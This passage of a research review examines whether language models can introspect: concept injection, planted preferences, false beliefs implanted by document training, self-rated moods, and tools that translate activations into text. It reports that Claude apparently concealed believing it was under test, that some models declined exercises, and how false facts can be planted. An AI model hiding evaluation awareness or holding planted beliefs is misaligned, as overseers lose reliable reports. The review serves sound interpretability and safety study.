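Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the state is correct.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state. A model may say correctly that it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because its training taught it to say so.
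- **Internality.** The influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before describing it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to output "love". Asked what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" without having recognised anything about itself.

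The definitions give different verdicts on the same reports:

| Report | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a transformer", learned in training | not introspection | not introspection | fails grounding |
| Temperature guessed from the model's own text | introspection | not introspection | fails internality |
| "I am thinking about love", after stimulation | introspection | plausibly introspection | fails metacognitive representation |

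Measurement has weaker requirements than introspection. A mercury thermometer measures temperature without registering anything about itself, so a model's reports could be good measurements even if they failed Lindsey's last criterion. Privileged access still matters in practice, because an evaluator gains little by asking the model if an outsider can learn the same thing just as easily from its text.

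### Planting a thought

To check whether an ordinary belief caused a report, researchers would need to know independently what the belief was. In most experiments, they avoid this problem by planting a known state in the model. They then ask about the state in words that don't reveal it, and compare the answers with those from runs without a planted state. If the input text is the same in both cases, any systematic difference in the answers must come from the planted state.

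Lindsey calls his version concept injection. To get a pattern for "bread", he records a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. He then tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network. While adding the pattern to the model's activations, he asks whether it detects an injected thought. The model succeeds only if it gives a coherent answer, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the word.

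With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one, so the true rate of false alarms is very probably below 3%. If so, a correct report is at least about seven times (0.20/0.03) as likely when there is an injection as any claim of detection is when there isn't. The absence of a correct report is much weaker evidence that there was no injection, because it happens in about 80% of trials with an injection and nearly all trials without one.

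An injected concept can influence a model's words without the model reporting it. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often made the model talk about the concept and ignore the question.

Lindsey also tested simpler explanations of the successes. The injections didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, as they would have if they had made the model more inclined to say yes in general. To test whether the model was claiming detections only as a way to mention the concept, Lindsey told it to name any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. However, the prompt had to tell the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but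 only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

Even a successful report may be only partly based on the state it describes. Claude described one injected thought as overly intense and standing out unnaturally. The experiment confirms that Claude detected and identified the concept, but Claude may have invented the rest of the description.

Lindsey also tested reports about intentions. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as its own. The text was the same both times, so the answer must have depended on the earlier activations. But the model hadn't chosen the word in either case, so its report could depend on its internal state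 and still be wrong about what had happened.

Post-training seems important for the ability to report injected thoughts. None of the base models Lindsey tested reported an injected thought more often when there was one than when there wasn't. The training that gives sceptics a reason to distrust self-reports may therefore also allow a model to report an injected thought.

### Noticing a change and locating it

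*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarises two objections about what models detect in these experiments. Singh and colleagues argue that a model may be detecting only that something is abnormal, and Hahami and colleagues found that injections partly push models towards answering "yes" in general. Zou and colleagues therefore designed a task in which "yes" is not a possible answer. The prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to answer with the label of the affected word or with "none". Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't use its own reply as evidence.

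| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Choosing a position at random would be right 10% of the time. These are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the results varied a great deal. With digits in a random order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection. The figures also overstate the models' ability, because the researchers used only the concepts each model had located best in a preliminary test. Random patterns of the same size did not work, so the models weren't responding merely to the size of the disturbance. But the task is to locate the change, and a model could do that without knowing which concept the researchers had injected.

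To find out how the models produced their answers, Zou and colleagues took the outputs of certain attention heads in one run and substituted them into another. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, strongly influenced whether the model reported any position at all. The researchers call these gate heads. One or two router heads in a later layer influenced which position the model named. In one test, the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their undisturbed outputs, the models answered "none" far more often, even if the router heads still carried the location.

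A model can therefore deny a change while some of its heads carry the information needed to report it. Zou and colleagues have not yet tested whether the gate heads also affect reports in the model's own words. If they do, training that made a model less likely to talk about its inner states could suppress a report without removing the state. Similarly, Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to decline to take part in his exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

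The study also gives a reason not to infer the strength of a state from the strength of a report. Concepts that the models located well produced changes in the gate heads at most 1.22 times as large as those from concepts they located badly, but the heads' attention matched the changes up to 3.85 times as well by one measure. Two states of equal strength may therefore lead to different reports because the model reads one more easily.

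### Planting preferences

An injected concept is an odd state for a model, because an experimenter adds it from outside while the model runs. Training can plant states that are more like ordinary ones. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character cares about five features of some product, to degrees that the researchers drew at random. Prometheus, for example, chooses hotels by their distance from the centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. The value of a hotel to him is

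*U* = Σ *pᵢ* · (*xᵢ* − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where *pᵢ*, between −100 and 100, is the weight he gives to feature *i*, and the fraction places the hotel between the lowest and highest possible values of that feature. Suppose his weights are 100 for guest rating and −50 for noise, and two hotels are alike in everything else. A hotel at 0.8 for rating and 0.6 for noise is worth 80 − 30 = 50, and one at 0.5 and 0.2 is worth 50 − 10 = 40, so he prefers the noisier hotel with the better rating.

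During training, the model saw pairs of options and the correct choices but never the weights. The weights were random, so the model couldn't infer them from common sense. The researchers then had the model make choices in some conversations and state in others how heavily it had weighted each feature. They estimated statistically which weights best explained its choices. Decision performance is the correlation between these estimated weights and the ones the researchers had tried to train into the model. Report accuracy is the correlation between the estimated weights and the ones the model stated.

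| Point in training | Decision performance | Report accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model had largely learned the preferences but could hardly describe them. By the later checkpoint, it described them accurately, although nobody had trained it to describe them.

Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the reports improved because the preferences moved to earlier layers. The training changed only small sets of weights added to each layer, which the researchers could remove a few layers at a time. The more accurate model depended on layers five or six places earlier than the less accurate one did. The mechanisms that the model already uses to put information into words may be able to access preferences stored in these earlier layers. In a further experiment that supports this idea, a 14-billion-weight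 model gave poor reports when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, and markedly better ones when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

A model could also have learned to choose and to report separately, in which case its reports would be accurate but not grounded. To test this, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. In each pair, the model built on the earlier checkpoint reported inaccurately and the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately, but both chose equally well. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the newly added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two patterns using a measure of attribution similarity, on which 1 would mean that the parts mattered in the same proportions for both tasks. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied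 most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

These scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They switched on only the added weights that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the normal effect on the other task returned. Recovering the same share took 8 to 12 times fewer components in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. This is good evidence that the accurate reports and the choices had a common cause. The comparison would work even if nobody could understand the reports.

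The method can distinguish groups of models but not yet individual models, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. An accurate model with a low score might be what the researchers call a correct confabulator, which gives the right answer through an unrelated process. They also found that two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, tended to report the opposite of what they chose, and they can't explain why.

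The preferences also belong to Prometheus, so the model may have learned a fact about him, as in the Spider-Man example. It could then use that fact both to choose his hotels and to describe his tastes. The report would still be grounded, since changing the stored fact would change both the choices and the description, but it would not show that the model had observed its own decision.

### Planting facts

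In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give a Llama model with 70 billion weights 24 false beliefs about the world, one at a time, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared a persuasive prompt, a targeted edit of the weights that store the fact, and further training on 40,000 generated documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The targeted edits did badly throughout. The prompt and the documents both led the model to use most of the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance.

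The researchers told both models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer according to what they actually believed. The prompted model often returned to the truth, while the model trained on documents usually kept the planted claim. The document-trained model also defended most claims through four rounds of argument with another model. In probes, the claims planted with documents mostly looked like real knowledge inside the model, while the prompted ones did not. Two models can therefore give the same report while in different internal states, and follow-up questions can help distinguish them. The instruction is an imperfect test, though, because it also told the models to use common sense, and the prompted model may simply have obeyed the newer instruction.

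*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a 2026 follow-up study, trained models on documents that took for granted whatever a marked block of the prompt stated. The trained models held facts in that block more firmly than models without this training held facts in an ordinary prompt. Under repeated push-back, however, they gave up those facts more easily than facts planted by training on documents about that one fact.

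Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. An evaluator who saw only one of these answers could not have known what the model believed.

Planting a fact with documents that state it in many forms could also teach a model to repeat the claim without believing it. Injection does not have this problem, and Atkinson and colleagues avoided it by never stating the weights. Slocum and colleagues' evidence against mere repetition comes from the indirect tasks, such as the maintenance estimate, where the model had to work out what followed from the claim.

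### Ratings of states that nobody planted

Some welfare assessments ask models to rate how they feel, with no planted state to check the answer against. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every reply, they asked for a rating from 0 to 9 in a side branch of the conversation. They first tested the probes by steering the models along each probe's direction. An independent judge could usually tell which of two replies they had steered towards the happier or more interested end.

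An evaluator wants to know the model's state before the question, but the ratings followed the probes much more closely when the researchers read the probes after it. Where a rating and its probe showed a clear positive link, the probe explained on average 2.0% of the variance in the ratings when read over the model's previous reply, and 13.6% when read at the start of the model's answer.

The rating question changed the state it was meant to measure. Compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally, it moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far. We could correct for this shift if it were always the same, but it wasn't. Readings at the start of one reply and the next normally had a median correlation of 0.50, while readings taken after the rating question had a correlation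 of only 0.12 with those from the normal continuation, so most of the shared information was lost.

The ratings still depended partly on the models' internal states. Steering a model along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to the other three in only nine combinations. In one Llama model, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for happiness, so it responded to an internal state but was wrongly labeled as happiness. Larger models' ratings were no more specific to the states they named.

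The probes may be measuring the emotion a text expresses rather than a state of the model, and the probe reading taken after the question may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Martorell and Bianchi also didn't let the models reason, and their largest model is small by current standards. Their results give more reason to doubt reports of moods than reports of beliefs. A model that has read a bridge's inspection report can work out again whether the bridge is safe when someone asks, but it has no similar record of what its mood was a moment ago.

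*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs by making two answers compete. A prompt might claim that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital. While the model reasons, the researchers copy its internal representations, one at a time, into a separate run of the same model, which describes them. The dominance of an answer is the share of representations whose descriptions mention it. If 30% of the representations have descriptions that mention "Paris" and 50% have descriptions that mention "New York", New York's dominance is higher by 0.20.

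The lead of one competing representation over another predicted the final answer in a Llama and a Gemma model, and strengthening one of them changed the answer in 67% to 85% of attempts. The researchers then showed the models examples labelled with the dominance of their own beliefs and asked them to label new ones. The models often did well above chance, and the researchers confirmed with a causal test that the models were monitoring their own states.

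This is better evidence of access to a belief-like state than a rating of happiness is, but "belief" here means little more than that an answer is prominent. "Paris" might be prominent because the model is rejecting it, although averaging over the whole answer makes a brief mention count for less. The models also learned from examples what their labels should refer to, so their ability to report dominance with those labels doesn't show that "I am 80% sure" normally reports the same thing.

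### Whether a model knows more than an observer

Song and colleagues repeated the temperature experiment with four newer models and varied what the models had to write. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. The models also judged the temperature of sentences that they or other models had written at very low or very high settings. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

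This was a hard test, because the network never receives the temperature as an input and can only infer it from the words that the program draws. Failing it is therefore only weak evidence that a model can't report a belief that its own computation produced. A related study is more relevant. As Atkinson and colleagues describe it, Song and other co-authors asked models for judgements about language and found that the apparent advantage of self-report came largely from similarity between models, so a different model that was similar enough could do nearly as well.

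Earlier studies had found an advantage, but in models that researchers had trained to describe themselves, whereas Song and colleagues tested models as released. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Belinda Li reports that models also have an advantage in explaining three aspects of their own computations, especially when there are few training examples. These findings are compatible with those of Song and colleagues if training can give a model an ability that it doesn't normally use. However, Li points out that training a model to explain itself may change the behaviour it is learning to explain.

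*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts methods that psychologists use to study self-knowledge in animals, which can't be asked questions. In one game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate. A model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong should pass on those questions. After controlling for features of a question that anyone could see, such as its topic and length, Ackerman found a weak link between the questions a model had answered correctly before and the ones it chose to answer itself. The partial correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. It reached nearly 0.5 when the spread of a model's token probabilities replaced its past accuracy. Newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study dates from August 2025. These models therefore had some private information about their confidence,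 but they used it unreliably.

Whether concept injection demonstrates privileged access depends on what the outsider is allowed to see. Someone who sees only the text can't know about the injection, so a model that reports one passes Li's test. Song and colleagues allow the outsider any method that uses no more computation. A simple program that reads the activations might detect the added pattern with very little computation, in which case the model's report wouldn't show privileged access by their standard.

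### Translating activations into text

If researchers could turn activations into readable text, they could compare that text with the model's own reports. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool to do this from two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns an activation into a plain-language description, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and both are trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

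The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. If one copy always wrote "calm" for a pattern that represents alarm, and the other learned to turn "calm" back into that pattern, the pair would get the full reward. In practice, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. But both copies start with the model's habits of speech, perhaps including how it talks about itself. If a self-report and a translation agree, both may come from the same learned phrase. A disagreement is more informative because a shared habit can't explain it.

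Simpler tools have less in common with the model they examine. One such tool is a "lens", a fixed formula for each layer that converts activations into a list of words for the concepts the model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* for an improved lens that reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. However, as Chalmers argues, knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to determine what the model believes.

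Evaluators increasingly need a second reading to check self-reports against. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's researchers now put more effort into inspecting activations, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. But the team does not consider its translation tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a translation contradicts a self-report, an evaluator has reason to investigate but shouldn't assume that the translation is right. Researchers can also use planted states to test these tools, by injecting a known concept and checking whether the tool names it.

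### From planted states to ordinary beliefs

A successful planting experiment shows that a planted state can cause a report in that model, but not that the model's states cause its reports in the same way when nobody has planted anything. Lindsey planted concepts rather than beliefs, and chose the layer and strength at which detection worked best. An ordinary belief may be weaker or lie elsewhere. He also asked about unexpected thoughts. The concept "bread" stands out in a conversation about something else, but the belief that a bridge is safe fits a conversation about that bridge, so a mechanism that detects out-of-place content would miss it.

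These differences also limit what missed injections show about a model's reports of its ordinary beliefs. A model that misses four injections out of five might report those beliefs more reliably, because its training gave it practice in putting them into words but none in detecting injections.

States planted by training are closer to ordinary ones, but the results for Prometheus and the other characters show that we can generalise little from them. The two checkpoints came from one model and had learned the same preferences, yet the reports were accurate at only one of them. Grounded reports about hotels at one point in training therefore do not guarantee grounded reports about hotels at another, and they are even less of a guarantee for other subjects, such as bridges.

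A planted estimate may also lack the support that an ordinary one has. In the study by Li, Wu and colleagues, for example, new tosses erased the steered coin estimates. A model's report of such an estimate could be accurate and grounded even though the estimate would be fragile.

The most direct test would apply the steering check for probes to a belief that the model formed on its own, such as 80% confidence that a bridge is safe after reading an inspection report. If the model's self-report is grounded, steering should change both the self-report and the model's decisions about that bridge, but not its confidence in other bridges. Because steering might act directly on the model's words, as in the "love" example, researchers should ask about the belief in several ways that share as little vocabulary as possible, such as requesting a percentage, offering a bet and asking in French.
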